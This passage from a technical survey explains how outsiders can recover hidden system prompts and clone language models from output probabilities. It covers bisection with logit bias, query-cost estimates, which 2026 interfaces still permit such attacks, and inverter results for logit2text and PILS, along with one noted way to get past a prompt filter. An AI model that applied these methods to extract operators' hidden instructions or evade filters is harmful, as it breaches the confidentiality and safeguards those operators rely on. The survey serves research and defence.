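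Linear signatures are easy to forge, because anyone who collects D independent outputs can combine them into new ones that satisfy all the equations. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, propose using the ellipsoid instead. They compared outputs from Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss, after adjusting each output to fit the linear signature of the model under test. Each output was still closer to the ellipsoid of the model that produced it than to any other model's, by several orders of magnitude.

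Every known method of forging this signature starts by fitting the ellipsoid, which takes at least D(D + 3)/2 outputs, or five for D = 2 and about 8.4 million for D = 4,096. The computation grows with the sixth power of D. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimate that fitting the ellipsoid of a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years. They warn against taking that figure literally, and they have not proved that a faster method is impossible.

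An attacker could also splice genuine outputs from different conversations into a false sequence, without forging any of them. Finlayson and colleagues suggest detecting this with an inverter, since the later outputs in a real sequence should contain traces of the earlier text.

Even the ranking of tokens by probability is informative. In the four-token model, token 1 always ranks between tokens 3 and 4 when there are no ties, so only 8 of the 24 possible rankings can occur. The rankings a model can produce therefore serve as a signature. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) prove in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that finding a matrix that can produce a given set of rankings is NP-hard, so an efficient general method of forgery is unlikely. They also found that the signature is sensitive to small changes in the weights. After one training step that changed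 no weight of Pythia-70M by more than about 0.0001, the model could produce none of the 100 full rankings they tested.

The rankings have to be long to serve as a signature, however. Telling Olmo 3 8B from its instruction-tuned version required the top 2,481 tokens of the ranking tested, far more than the 20 that OpenAI's interface offers. Full rankings also leak an approximate copy of the output layer, so a provider that wants to offer a signature safely has to choose a ranking long enough to identify the model but too short to reveal that layer.

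### Low rank across whole sequences

The softmax bottleneck concerns one token at a time, but Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found a related pattern in longer stretches of text. They build a matrix with one row for each "history", such as a prompt, and a group of columns for each "future", a piece of text that might follow. The entries for each pair are the model's next-token logits after the history followed by the future, minus the average of those logits.

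This matrix could have a very high rank, because the hidden vector after a long continuation can depend on the prompt in complicated ways. Tests on a range of open-weight models used up to 10,000 histories and the same number of futures, and kept the 50 most likely tokens for each future. Matrices of much lower rank approximated the results well. For OLMo 7B, the error fell steadily as the rank allowed for the approximation rose from 5 to 500. The pattern was similar for large and small samples of the matrix.

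The single-token limit is exact and holds even before training, because it comes from the shape of *W*. The pattern over sequences is only approximate and appears early in training. Golowich and colleagues also show that the single-token limit does not explain this pattern.

They used the low-rank structure to generate text from a prompt without giving the model that prompt. They wrote the target prompt's row as a weighted sum of the rows for unrelated or nonsensical prompts. They then queried OLMo 1B only on the nonsensical prompts and combined the resulting logits with the same weights. The continuations were coherent, and their probabilities were closer to the real model's than those of earlier training checkpoints. They note that someone could use this method to get past a filter that blocks certain prompts.

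A hidden system prompt also has a row in this matrix, and an outsider who can send messages and read logits can measure some of its entries. If the method worked there, the outsider could imitate the assistant's behaviour without recovering any of its instructions. That might be enough for a rival who wants a clone, but it would be of little use to an auditor, because a set of weights on nonsensical prompts contains no readable instruction.

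*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) studies the idealised case where the rank is exactly low. It describes such models as essentially equivalent to a simple recurrent network whose state is updated linearly, depending on the latest token. Golowich and colleagues prove that a learner who can query logits can learn these models efficiently. If noisy parity functions are hard to learn, as is commonly assumed, a learner who sees only sampled text cannot do so in the worst case. Logits therefore have a formal advantage over text for copying a model, but this result does not directly address recovering a prompt.

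### From the hidden vector to the prompt

The algebra undoes only the last step of the model's computation. The model computes *h* from the prompt through dozens of nonlinear layers, and no comparable formula reverses them.

*h* is probably large enough to hold the prompt. A 30-token prompt from a vocabulary of 32,000 needs at most 449 bits, while the 4,096 numbers in *h* take up 65,536 bits at 16-bit precision. But the model computes *h* to predict the next token, so *h* may not represent the earlier words in a form that is easy to read.

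Słowikowski and Majewski make a similar distinction for GPT-2. Different inputs provably produce different sets of hidden states, so there is only one right answer, but it is difficult to compute. Someone reading an assistant's output has less information than Słowikowski and Majewski had, because the vectors start only at the end of the prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) covers exact recovery from internal activations, a different problem because it requires access to the inside of the model.

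Checking a candidate prompt is much easier than finding the right one. An outsider can run the same model on a candidate and compare its log-ratios with those from the hidden prompt, without knowing *W*. But there are about 10¹³⁵ possible 30-token prompts, so they need a way to choose good candidates. Inverters learn to do this from examples, while search methods try to improve a guess step by step.

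Limited precision causes a further loss because some directions of *h* barely affect the logits. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) calls these directions the "dark space" and, following an earlier definition, takes them to be the ones belonging to the smallest 5% of the singular values of *W*, which would be about 200 directions for D = 4,096. The log-ratios still contain those parts of *h* in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors in the logprobs could swamp them, as a small error did in the example with nearly dependent rows. Nazir and colleagues' description of their compression as lossless therefore applies only to exact numbers.

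An outsider with fewer than D log-ratios cannot determine *h* in general. The top 20 logprobs yield 19 log-ratios, which give 19 equations for thousands of unknowns. Even so few log-ratios can reveal something about the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property of the input, on a model's highest logits. The probes performed better than chance with only the top 20 logits and as few as 100 training examples. They could also predict some properties that the query had not asked about. Predicting a property better than chance does not require the full hidden vector, but it is much easier than recovering the wording of a prompt.

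## Reading probabilities through a restricted interface

An interface that returns only the most likely token can still reveal the whole next-token distribution if it accepts a logit bias and a temperature of 0. Morris and colleagues showed in 2023 how to do this by bisection. For each token, their method repeatedly halves a range of biases to find the smallest one that makes that token the most likely.

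### Bisection

In the three-token example from the start, the logit of " midnight" is 3 below that of " time", though the caller does not know this. Suppose the caller assumes that the gap is between 0 and 10 and always tries the midpoint of the remaining range:

| Bias on " midnight" | Token returned | Remaining range for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | " midnight" | 0 to 5 |
| 2.5 | " time" | 2.5 to 5 |
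| 3.75 | " midnight" | 2.5 to 3.75 |
| 3.125 | " midnight" | 2.5 to 3.125 |
| 2.8125 | " time" | 2.8125 to 3.125 |

Each query halves the range and so adds one bit of precision. Morris and colleagues' version doesn't assume an upper limit, so it starts with a tiny bias, doubles it until the token becomes the most likely one, and then starts halving the range. If an interface caps the bias at 100, the search cannot measure larger gaps, but Carlini and colleagues report that with most models a bias within that cap was enough for every token on the prompts they used.

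After repeating the search for every token in the vocabulary, the caller sets the top token's logit to 0 and every other logit to minus its gap. In this example, the logits are 0, −3 and −4. The softmax turns these into 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, the same probabilities as before, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax's output. The searches are independent, so the caller can run them in parallel.

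A caller who has measured only some of the tokens cannot apply the softmax, because its denominator includes all of them. Nazir and colleagues therefore also read the logprob of the top token, which OpenAI's interface displayed, and calculate the other logprobs from it. For " midnight" this gives −0.07 − 3 = −3.07. (Their paper adds the bias instead of subtracting it, which must be a slip.) In principle, their own inverter, PILS, does not require even the top logprob, because it uses log-ratios, and the log-ratio of two tokens is the difference between their gaps.

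### The number of queries

Reading Llama 2's full distribution at 16 bits per logprob takes 32,000 × 16 = 512,000 queries. PILS needs only D + 1 = 4,097 logprobs, which take 4,097 × 16, or about 66,000 queries. At ten queries a second, the full distribution takes about 14 hours and the logprobs PILS needs take less than two.

The saving is larger for models with larger vocabularies. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Nazir and colleagues report that logit2text would need 100,277 logprobs per generation step and PILS about 4,600, so PILS could read 21 steps with fewer logprobs than logit2text needs for one. The 4,600 figure is Finlayson and colleagues' upper limit on the model's hidden size, so PILS may need fewer.

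Reading many steps by bisection would still be slow, since sixteen steps of Llama 2 would take about a million queries. A logit bias also normally applies to the whole completion, so a bias large enough to test a token at step ten could change the nine tokens before it. To prevent that, the caller would have to supply those nine tokens and have the model continue from there, which works only if the interface allows callers to write the start of the answer.

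Carlini and colleagues found two ways to reduce the number of queries. One needs an interface that returns the five highest logprobs after applying the bias. The caller adds the same large bias *B* to four tokens, which lifts them into the top five. The fifth token is the one that ranks first without the bias. Subtracting its logprob and *B* from the logprob of each of the four gives the difference between that token's original logit and the fifth token's. One query therefore measures four tokens without a search.

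The other method works without logprobs and biases many tokens at once. If the API returns token *k*, that token's biased logit must be at least as high as every other token's, so each answer gives an inequality for every other token. The caller then chooses the next biases to narrow the remaining ranges of possible logits as much as possible. A query that biases one token has two possible answers, so it yields at most one bit. A query that biases 300 tokens, the most OpenAI allowed at the time, has up to 301 possible answers and can yield about eight bits.

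Carlini and colleagues measured the precision of several methods and the number of queries each needs per logit. The last two columns below show these query counts multiplied by the number of tokens that PILS and logit2text would need for Llama 2.

| What the interface shows | Method | Bits of precision | Queries per logit | 4,097 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs | Bias four tokens at a time | 23.0 | 0.25 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
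| Top logprob | Lower one token by 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 | 4,100 | 32,000 |
| Top token | Bisection, one token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 | 41,000 | 320,000 |
| Top token | Bias many tokens at once | 18.0 | 3.7 | 15,000 | 118,000 |

The method in the second row lowers one token's logit, which makes the top token slightly more likely. The size of the increase reveals the lowered token's probability, but for a rare token the increase is tiny, and rounding can hide it. In the third row, ordinary bisection took ten queries to get about seven bits, so one query per bit is optimistic. The best method without logprobs would need about 15,000 queries, far fewer than the standard estimate of 66,000.

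PILS needs only part of the distribution, but the low rank also reduces the number of queries needed to recover all of it. Finlayson and colleagues first collect D full distributions as a basis, using one of the slower methods, and then need only D values from any later distribution. For a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, with five logprobs per query, they estimate about 800 queries per distribution instead of 20,000 or more. Collecting the basis would cost about $500, and anyone could then reuse it until the model's output layer was updated.

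These figures are for reading one hidden prompt. Training an inverter is far more expensive if the training data has to come through the same interface. Reading one generation step for each of the 2.3 million prompts in Instructions-2M, at 66,000 queries per prompt, would take roughly 150 billion queries, or about $750,000 at the price per query that Finlayson and colleagues assumed in 2024. Morris and colleagues and Nazir and colleagues avoided this cost by training on open-weight models whose probabilities they could read directly. Bisection is most practical when a company deploys an open-weight model with a hidden prompt, because the attacker can train the inverter on a local copy and needs the interface only to read the hidden prompt's distribution. With a closed model, the attacker would need a much smaller training set or an inverter that transfers from another model.

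### Bisection against repeated sampling

If an interface doesn't offer logit bias, a caller can sample the next token many times and count how often each token appears. Morris and colleagues compared sampling with bisection by running Llama 2 locally and simulating an interface that returned only the top token and accepted one logit bias per query. They then passed the estimated distributions to their inverter. Bisection needed fewer queries than sampling to produce distributions the inverter could use.

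They attribute this to the very unlikely tokens, which are informative but almost never appear in samples. A token with a probability of one in a million would appear about 100 times in 100 million samples, which gives a typical error of 10%. The same samples provide estimates for every token, so the 100 million samples should be compared with the 512,000 queries that bisection needs for the whole vocabulary. But many tokens can be much rarer. If a token's logit is 20 below the top token's, its probability is at most about two in a billion. A token that never appears gets an estimate of zero, which has no logarithm, so the caller has to substitute a guess.

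Some interfaces make sampling easier by returning several completions per request. As of October 2026, OpenAI's reference page lists a limit of 128 completions of one prompt per request. At that limit, 100 million samples would take about 780,000 requests, though the caller would still pay for every token generated.

The simulation favoured bisection in one respect, because a local model can be made to answer the same query identically every time, while the answers from OpenAI's interface varied slightly. If the size of a gap differs by 0.01 between two copies of a model, bisection cannot measure it more precisely than that. Starting from a range of 100, bisection reaches this limit after about 13 halvings, so the last few of 16 bits would be noise.

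Finlayson and colleagues dealt with the variation by assuming that the service chose at random among a few slightly different distributions. They identified each distribution by the difference between the logprobs of its top two tokens and grouped the answers by distribution. With four distributions, the estimated number of queries rose from 25,000 to 133,000. The technique requires logprobs, so it doesn't help a caller who sees only the top token.

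### What providers changed in 2024

In January 2024, OpenAI's interface returned the top five logprobs after applying any logit bias, so a caller could measure four tokens per query. Carlini and colleagues reported their attack to the providers before publishing it in 2024. Before the paper came out, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the top logprobs, which blocked the method, and Google, whose PaLM 2 interface was also vulnerable, added its own protections.

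In 2023, OpenAI blocked a related way of reading probabilities. Its interface had an "echo" setting that returned the prompt along with the completion. When a caller used it with the logprobs setting, a single query returned the top logprobs at every position in a long text. OpenAI stopped allowing the two settings together but still allowed each separately.

The 2024 change didn't affect bisection, which needs only the identity of the winning token. Finlayson and colleagues thought that OpenAI was relying on the number of queries bisection takes to deter attackers. They estimated 800,000 queries per distribution, for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a precision of one millionth. However, they appear to have used a base-10 logarithm. Bisection halves the range at each step, which calls for base 2 and gives about 2.7 million queries. In 2025, Nazir and colleagues still described OpenAI's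 interface as one where bisection would work.

### What interfaces return in 2026

OpenAI warns on its reference page that support for settings differs between models, especially newer reasoning models, which generate intermediate reasoning before they answer. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, documents the exceptions more fully. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports testing which settings gpt-5-chat-latest accepted, a case the official pages do not cover.

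| Interface | Date | Logprobs | Logit bias | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Chat Completions, where the model supports the settings | October 2026 | Up to 20 | −100 to 100 | Yes |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 models with reasoning on | 2026 | No | Not among the settings to remove | No |
| OpenAI's reasoning models on Microsoft's Azure | August 2025 | No | No | No |
| gpt-5-chat-latest | Before its July 2026 shutdown date | No | Yes | Yes |
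| Anthropic's interface for programs written for OpenAI's models | 2026 | Ignored | Ignored | Not on Claude 4.7 and later |

The gpt-5-chat-latest model offered a logit bias and greedy decoding but no logprobs, which is the case bisection was designed for. The evidence for this is only one developer's trial and error, and according to another post in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, logit bias worked only at a temperature of 0 or 1. OpenAI announced that it would shut the model down on 23 July 2026. It set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which much of the research into commercial interfaces relied on.

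OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 does not tell developers to remove logit bias when reasoning is on. Even if the models accept it, bisection would not work in its usual form without greedy decoding. A caller could look for the bias at which a token appears as often as the one that is normally most frequent, but each step of the search would take many samples. The model would probably also write different reasoning before each answer, so the answer's first-token distribution could change between calls. The GPT-6 models that let developers turn reasoning off are more promising targets.

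Services built on other models may be less restrictive. For example, Weights & Biases, a machine-learning software company, has a hosted service whose published request format included fields for logprobs, top logprobs and logit bias as of May 2026. Some models behind the service may not support all of these fields.

Probabilities reveal information about a hidden prompt only if they come from calls that include it. Someone with a local copy of an open-weight model can read every probability it computes, but not the probabilities that a company's deployed copy computes from its hidden instructions. Similarly, a developer who builds an app on OpenAI's models can request logprobs, but the app's users see only what the developer passes on. Most chat apps pass on only text and don't let users adjust temperature or logit bias. Bisection therefore requires a service that adds a hidden prompt and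 lets its callers control these settings.

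## Experiments with inverters trained on probabilities

Logit2text, the first inverter trained on a language model's probabilities, uses a single next-token distribution. Its 2025 successor, PILS, uses a distribution from each of up to 64 generation steps and recovers about twice as many of Llama 2 Chat's prompts word for word.

### How logit2text works

Morris and colleagues built logit2text in 2023 from T5-base, a language model with 222 million parameters. T5 consists of an encoder, which converts an input text into a sequence of vectors, and a decoder, which writes a new text while drawing on those vectors. The encoder expects each token of its input as a list of 768 numbers. Logit2text puts Llama 2's 32,000 probabilities into that form and then writes the prompt:

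1. Take the logarithm of every probability, keeping the tokens in their fixed vocabulary order.
2. Cut the list into 42 pieces of 768 logprobs. The last piece has only 512, so zeros fill the remaining 256 places.
3. Pass each piece through its own small neural network, which outputs 768 numbers.
4. Give the 42 resulting vectors to T5's encoder, as if they were the tokens of a 42-token text.
5. Let the decoder write the prompt, one token at a time.

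Each piece contains tokens that are next to each other in the vocabulary, not a meaningful group of words, so the inverter has to learn from examples what a high or low value at each position implies. T5's earlier training on text probably helps most in the last step, because the decoder can already write fluent English. That training would also explain why the inverter's wrong answers read so well.

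Morris and colleagues trained one inverter for the raw Llama 2 7B and another for its chat version. They trained each for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) on Instructions-2M, with a limit of 64 tokens per prompt. About 78% of that dataset comes from a single collection, LaMini, whose prompts average 21 words. The main results are therefore mostly about short instructions from one source.

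### What logit2text recovered

| Target model | Test prompts | BLEU | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Instructions-2M | 59.2 | 26.6% | 77.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca Code | 46.2 | 10.5% | 74.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | Anthropic HH | 25.1 | 6.3% | 55.8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Instructions-2M | 58.3 | 23.4% | 75.8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca Code | 44.4 | 8.2% | 73.9 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Anthropic HH | 25.6 | 6.6% | 54.2 |

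The exact-match figures on Instructions-2M have standard errors of almost three points, which suggests a test sample of only about 250 prompts. The 3.2-point gap between the raw and chat versions could easily be due to chance.

On coding requests, token F1 hardly fell but exact match dropped by more than half. The inverter still recovered most of the words, but it made at least one mistake in many more prompts. On the Anthropic HH prompts, its recoveries averaged 39.5 tokens, while the real prompts averaged 17.9. At those lengths, a recovery cannot score above about 62 in token F1 even if it contains every word of the original, so part of the low score comes from the extra length.

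On the familiar test set, the inverter's typical error was a sentence with the right structure but the wrong names, as when it turned the question about Steinbeck into one about Salinger. In the randomly selected examples that Morris and colleagues print, it always got right whether the prompt ended in punctuation. To measure the problem with names, they inserted personal details from two collections of biographies into instruction templates and counted how often the inverter recovered each detail. For the raw Llama 2 7B, it recovered the country in 76% to 87% of cases, depending on the collection, and the nationality in 34% to 65%. It recovered the month in 15% to 18%, the day in 9% to 14%, the first name in 3% to 6% and the last name in about 1%.

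Some wrong answers resembled the right ones. The inverter turned a question about the Qatari independence movement into one about Quakerism, "Andrejs Kisins" into "André" and "raoul" into "Ray". The distribution evidently contained some trace of these names, but not enough for this inverter to reproduce them. In other cases the name disappeared. A shopping problem about Qahtani, who needs three loaves of bread, became one about Sally, who buys candy and chips.

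There are two plausible reasons for this, and the experiment doesn't separate them. The first is limited training data. Morris and colleagues note that Instructions-2M contains only a narrow range of personal information, and an inverter that has seen "Uzbekistan" many times and "Qahtani" never will tend to write what it has seen. More varied training prompts would help with that. The second is that a single distribution may contain little information about a name. In the Steinbeck example, the raw probabilities favoured neither *Of Mice and Men* nor *The Catcher in the Rye*. More training data won't help the inverter recover a name if the probabilities contain almost no information about it.

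### What the inverter needs from its input

Morris and colleagues also ran smaller experiments to see which parts of the design mattered. They trained for 40 epochs on one million prompts, with a limit of 16 tokens. Most of the tests used the smallest version of GPT-2 as the target and a T5 model with 60 million parameters as the inverter. This pair reached a BLEU of 38.5. The scores below are comparable with one another but not with the main results.

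In one experiment, the inverter received only the K most likely tokens' values, with every other value set to the minimum:

| K | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 17.3 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 17.3 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 | 21.4 | 39.2 |
| 10,000 | 30.7 | 52.0 |
| 32,000 (all) | 38.5 | 60.1 |

The top 1,000 tokens account for 98% of the probability on average, but an inverter given only those tokens' probabilities loses almost half its BLEU score. An interface that returns the top 20 logprobs would fall between the second and third rows, where the inverter recovers almost nothing.

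These results seem to conflict with the algebra, since 10,000 logprobs are more than enough to determine the final hidden state of a model like Llama 2. The likely explanation is that the set of top tokens changes from prompt to prompt. An inverter that always received logprobs for the same few thousand tokens could learn what each number means. Here, different tokens are missing each time, and the inverter would have to learn how to fill the gaps. The table therefore measures how well this inverter used incomplete lists, which may contain much more information than it recovered.

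Two other experiments changed the form of the input while keeping all the tokens. When the inverter read raw logits instead of logprobs, BLEU fell from 38.5 to 29.9. Logits contain all the information in logprobs, so the drop must come from how easily the inverter can learn from each form. In the other experiment, Morris and colleagues projected the whole distribution down to a single vector of the width that T5 takes as input, instead of cutting it into pieces. BLEU fell to 4.1. They concluded that the projection had lost significant information, but the results from PILS cast doubt on this explanation.

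Larger inverters did better. With the smallest GPT-2 as the target, BLEU rose from 38.5 with a 60-million-parameter inverter to 44.5 with 220 million parameters and 47.8 with 738 million. Morris and colleagues took this as a sign that scaling up the inverter could improve recovery further. But they used the 222-million-parameter T5-base for their main results, as did Nazir and colleagues two years later, so this approach can probably do better than the published recovery rates.

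Morris and colleagues tried to correct the inverter's mistakes over several rounds, but the results got worse. Some of them had earlier recovered text from embeddings this way, by repeatedly adjusting a guess until its embedding came close to the target. For probabilities, the team trained a second model that takes the hidden prompt's distribution, a guess, and the distribution that the guess produces. BLEU was 59.2 without correction, 58.7 after one round, and 56.4 after five. Most of the guesses in the training data had a BLEU below 20, so the model was rarely trained to fix the last few errors in a nearly correct prompt. The team leaves open whether different training would make the method work.

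### The size of the target model

A larger model puts a prompt through more processing before it outputs a distribution, which might make the prompt harder to recover. Earlier work on image classifiers had found an effect of this kind, with inversion becoming more difficult as the number of layers grew. Morris and colleagues tested it on four versions of GPT-2, again in the reduced setting and with the 60-million-parameter inverter:

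| GPT-2 version | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million parameters | 38.5 | 60.1 |
| 355 million | 38.4 | 59.8 |
| 774 million | 39.4 | 60.2 |
| 1,558 million | 39.2 | 60.0 |

The four models were about equally invertible, despite a thirteenfold difference in size. This is some evidence that depth alone does not protect a prompt, but the experiment covered only one old family of models and prompts of at most 16 tokens. It also used the smallest inverter tested. The largest inverter scored nine BLEU points higher on the same target, a far bigger gap than any between targets, so differences between targets might appear with a stronger inverter.

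Neither group trained an inverter on a large target model. Nazir and colleagues went no larger than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters. Morris and colleagues tested their inverters on the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, but they had trained those inverters on the 7B version, so the results are better evidence about transfer between models than about size. These experiments don't show how well an inverter would do if it were trained on a 70-billion-parameter model, or on anything close to a current commercial one.

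### How PILS works

Logit2text uses only the distribution for the first token of the answer. Morris and colleagues themselves suggested that later inverters could use predictions from more than one position. The obstacle was volume, since every additional step would bring another 32,000 numbers. Nazir and colleagues removed most of it in 2025 by compressing each distribution to roughly the size of the hidden vector behind it. For Llama 2 7B, PILS works as follows:

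1. The target model answers the hidden prompt by greedy decoding. At each step, record the logprobs of a fixed random set of 4,196 tokens and of one reference token.
2. Subtract the reference token's logprob from each of the others, which gives log-ratios that are linear in the final hidden vector.
3. Pass the 4,196 log-ratios through an adapter, a small network with a nonlinear function, which converts them into the 768 numbers that T5's encoder expects.
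4. Give the encoder one such vector per generation step, in order.
5. Let the decoder write the prompt.

PILS with 16 steps gives its encoder 16 vectors, fewer than the 42 that logit2text uses for one distribution, so reading more of the answer doesn't add to the encoder's work. The encoder never receives the answer as text, but the distributions implicitly contain it because the decoding is greedy.

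With a single generation step, PILS and logit2text have the same information, so they should do about equally well. They did on the raw Llama 2 7B, where PILS recovered 27.0% of prompts exactly and logit2text 26.6%. Compression by itself therefore adds little accuracy, but it is useful because it makes long sequences practical to use.

One-step PILS gives T5 a single vector of 768 numbers and performs no worse for it, although Morris and colleagues blamed this kind of bottleneck for the collapse to a BLEU of 4.1 in their projection experiment. A vector of that size can evidently hold what the inverter needs, so the earlier projection may have failed because of how it produced the vector. Nazir and colleagues chose a nonlinear adapter because a linear one would lose information when the target's hidden vector is longer than T5's, and their input also has a simpler relationship to the hidden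 state. This explanation is a conjecture, because the two experiments also differ in their targets and training data.

Running the target model is the slowest part of training, so Nazir and colleagues computed its outputs once and saved them. They report that two million 16-step generations take up more than 500 gigabytes even when compressed, which is consistent with 2 million prompts × 16 steps × 4,196 numbers × 4 bytes = 537 gigabytes. The full distributions would have needed about 4.1 terabytes, and doubling the number of steps doubles either figure. Training the main inverter then took about a week on four Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics cards, which a university group or a small company could afford.

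### More generation steps

Nazir and colleagues trained inverters on different numbers of steps and tested some of them on more steps than they had trained on. The table gives exact-match rates:

| Target model | Steps in training | Steps at test | Instructions-2M | Alpaca Code | Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 1 | 1 | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 16 | 16 | 40.5% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
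| Llama 2 7B Chat | 16 | 32 | 45.4% | 56.7% | 9.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 32 | 32 | 47.0% | 59.6% | 11.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 32 | 64 | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 1 | 27.0% | 9.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 16 | 16 | 44.7% | 34.6% | 27.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 16 | 32 | 51.2% | 48.1% | 35.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 16 | 16 | 30.2% | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 16 | 32 | 32.6% | 21.6% | 5.1% |

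On Llama 2 Chat, increasing the number of steps from one to 64 raised exact match on familiar prompts from 24% to 51%. The first 15 extra steps added 16 points, and the remaining 48 added about 11. According to Nazir and colleagues, more steps help because a model may reveal nothing about some part of the prompt until it reaches the corresponding part of its answer, where it often repeats or paraphrases the prompt.

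The inverter trained on only 16 steps improved when it was given 32. For familiar prompts to Llama 2 Chat, it came within two points of an inverter trained on 32 steps, a difference of about one standard error. An attacker can therefore save a lot of storage by training on short answers and still using long ones for inversion. The benefit levels off, and an inverter trained on a single step doesn't improve with more. The improvement on longer sequences surprised Nazir and colleagues, who suggest that it comes from T5 itself. T5 had processed longer sequences in its original training, and it represents positions relative to one another, so position 20 doesn't require parameters that 16-step training would have left unused.

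The largest gain was on coding requests to Llama 2 Chat, where 16 more steps at test time raised exact match from 23.4% to 56.7%. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 5 to 27 points for the gains from this change, but its results go up to 33.) One of the paper's examples shows why the cut-off at 16 might matter so much. The hidden prompt asks for a Python script to average the numbers in an array. Llama 2 Chat's response begins with "Sure!", introduces a simple Python script and restates the task. If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the first 16 tokens end just before "an array". Thirty-two steps cover the whole restatement and the start of the code.

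On the Anthropic HH prompts, additional steps raised exact match from 4.1% to 35.4% with raw Llama 2, but only from 1.5% to 9.9% with the chat version. Many of these prompts are requests for something harmful, which the chat model refuses. Its answer to a request for the best way to kill a person, for example, opens by saying that it cannot fulfil the request and is just an AI. The same opening would fit many other prompts, so additional steps of a refusal reveal less about the prompt than additional steps of a real answer. Safety training seems to partly conceal these prompts as a side effect.

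For the raw model, asking for the prompt still works better than PILS on unfamiliar data. The best extraction string, chosen after seeing the results, recovered 61.5% of the coding prompts and 64.5% of the HH prompts exactly, while PILS recovered 48.1% and 35.4%. PILS did better on Instructions-2M, with 51.2% compared to 36.5%.

An outsider who had to collect the probabilities through a restricted interface would need about 4.2 million queries to reach the 51% recovery rate, at 66,000 queries for each of 64 steps. At ten queries a second, this would take nearly five days. Stopping at 16 steps would take a quarter as many queries but lower the expected recovery rate to around 40%. The published results don't include the errors that such an interface would introduce.

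### The lower score on Llama 3.1

PILS recovered 32.6% of familiar prompts to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, compared with 45.4% for Llama 2 Chat with the same numbers of steps. Nazir and colleagues suggest that the newer model's more robust training in safety and instruction-following makes inversion harder. If so, recovery rates could be even lower on current models, which have had far more of this training.

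Another possible cause is that the inverters were trained for different lengths of time, 50 epochs for Llama 3.1 and 100 for Llama 2 Chat. Nazir and colleagues call the Llama 3.1 results preliminary, and they report no results for the raw Llama 3.1 model, which would have shown how much of the difference comes from the later training stages. For Llama 2, the score on familiar prompts was only four points lower after those stages (44.7% for the raw model and 40.5% for the chat version, both at 16 steps). The gap between the two chat models is ten points at 16 steps, so either Llama 3.1's later training has a much stronger effect or something else is also involved. The difference in model size, one billion parameters, is unlikely to be the reason.

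### Why the scores for logit2text differ

Published results for logit2text on Llama 2 7B Chat range from near zero to more than a quarter of prompts recovered exactly:

| Where the result appears | Version or training | BLEU | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Main results | 58.3 | 23.4% |
| Nazir and colleagues | "L2T++" | 58.3 | 23.4% |
| Nazir and colleagues | "L2T" | 51.7 | 17.0% |
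| *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* | 15,000 training prompts per dataset | 21.5 | 0.05% |

The second and third rows come from two versions of the method. Nazir and colleagues describe L2T++ only as a variant that the original researchers optimised for Llama 2 Chat. The 2023 paper doesn't separate the versions. Its main table gives a BLEU of 58 for the chat model, but its text gives 52, compared with 59 for the raw model. The 52 matches the score for plain L2T, so the table apparently shows L2T++ and the text L2T.

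Morris and colleagues use the difference between 59 and 52 to suggest that chat training may reduce the information in the next-token probabilities. With the optimised variant, the difference is one point, so much of it depended on the inverter. The choice of variant also affects how large the advance from PILS looks. PILS reached 51.1%, which is three times the score of plain L2T but 2.2 times that of L2T++. Nazir and colleagues use the stronger variant for their headline comparison, which is the fairer choice.

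Zhang and colleagues' 2024 comparison gives another figure for the chat model, 26.6% exact match. Morris and colleagues report that number for the raw model, so it may come from the wrong row of their table.

The last row of the table comes from *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, which introduces a text-reading inverter called Inv2A and retrains logit2text as a baseline. The retrained version recovered about two of 4,000 test prompts exactly. Unfamiliar prompts can't explain this result, because all eight datasets in the test are among the sources of Instructions-2M. Even on LaMini, which makes up most of Instructions-2M, the retrained version's BLEU was only 19.8.

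The baseline had much less training than the original inverter, which processed about 230 million examples. The researchers trained the baseline for 25 epochs on 15,000 prompts from each dataset, so it processed 375,000 examples if they trained one inverter per dataset, or 3 million if they pooled all eight. They also set no limit on prompt length, whereas the original experiments limited prompts to 64 tokens. According to the paper's appendix, they first fine-tuned the target model on each dataset, so its probabilities would have differed from those of the standard Llama 2 Chat.

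BLEU averaged 21.5 across the eight datasets but varied widely. ArXiv Math scored 63.5, while the other seven scored between 8.5 and 19.8, with an average of 15.5. Two of the examples printed in the paper are questions that open with the same sentence about an AI assistant with expertise in math. If that opening is common in ArXiv Math, an inverter could get a good part of its score there by writing it every time.

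The near-zero result is therefore poor evidence about how much a distribution reveals, but it does show that logit2text needs a lot of training data, which matters to anyone collecting examples through a paid interface. Cutting a distribution into arbitrary pieces gives T5 an input unlike anything in its original training, and 15,000 prompts are apparently too few for it to learn to use that input. It is unclear whether PILS would do better with a small training set, since Nazir and colleagues trained their main inverters on the full two million prompts.

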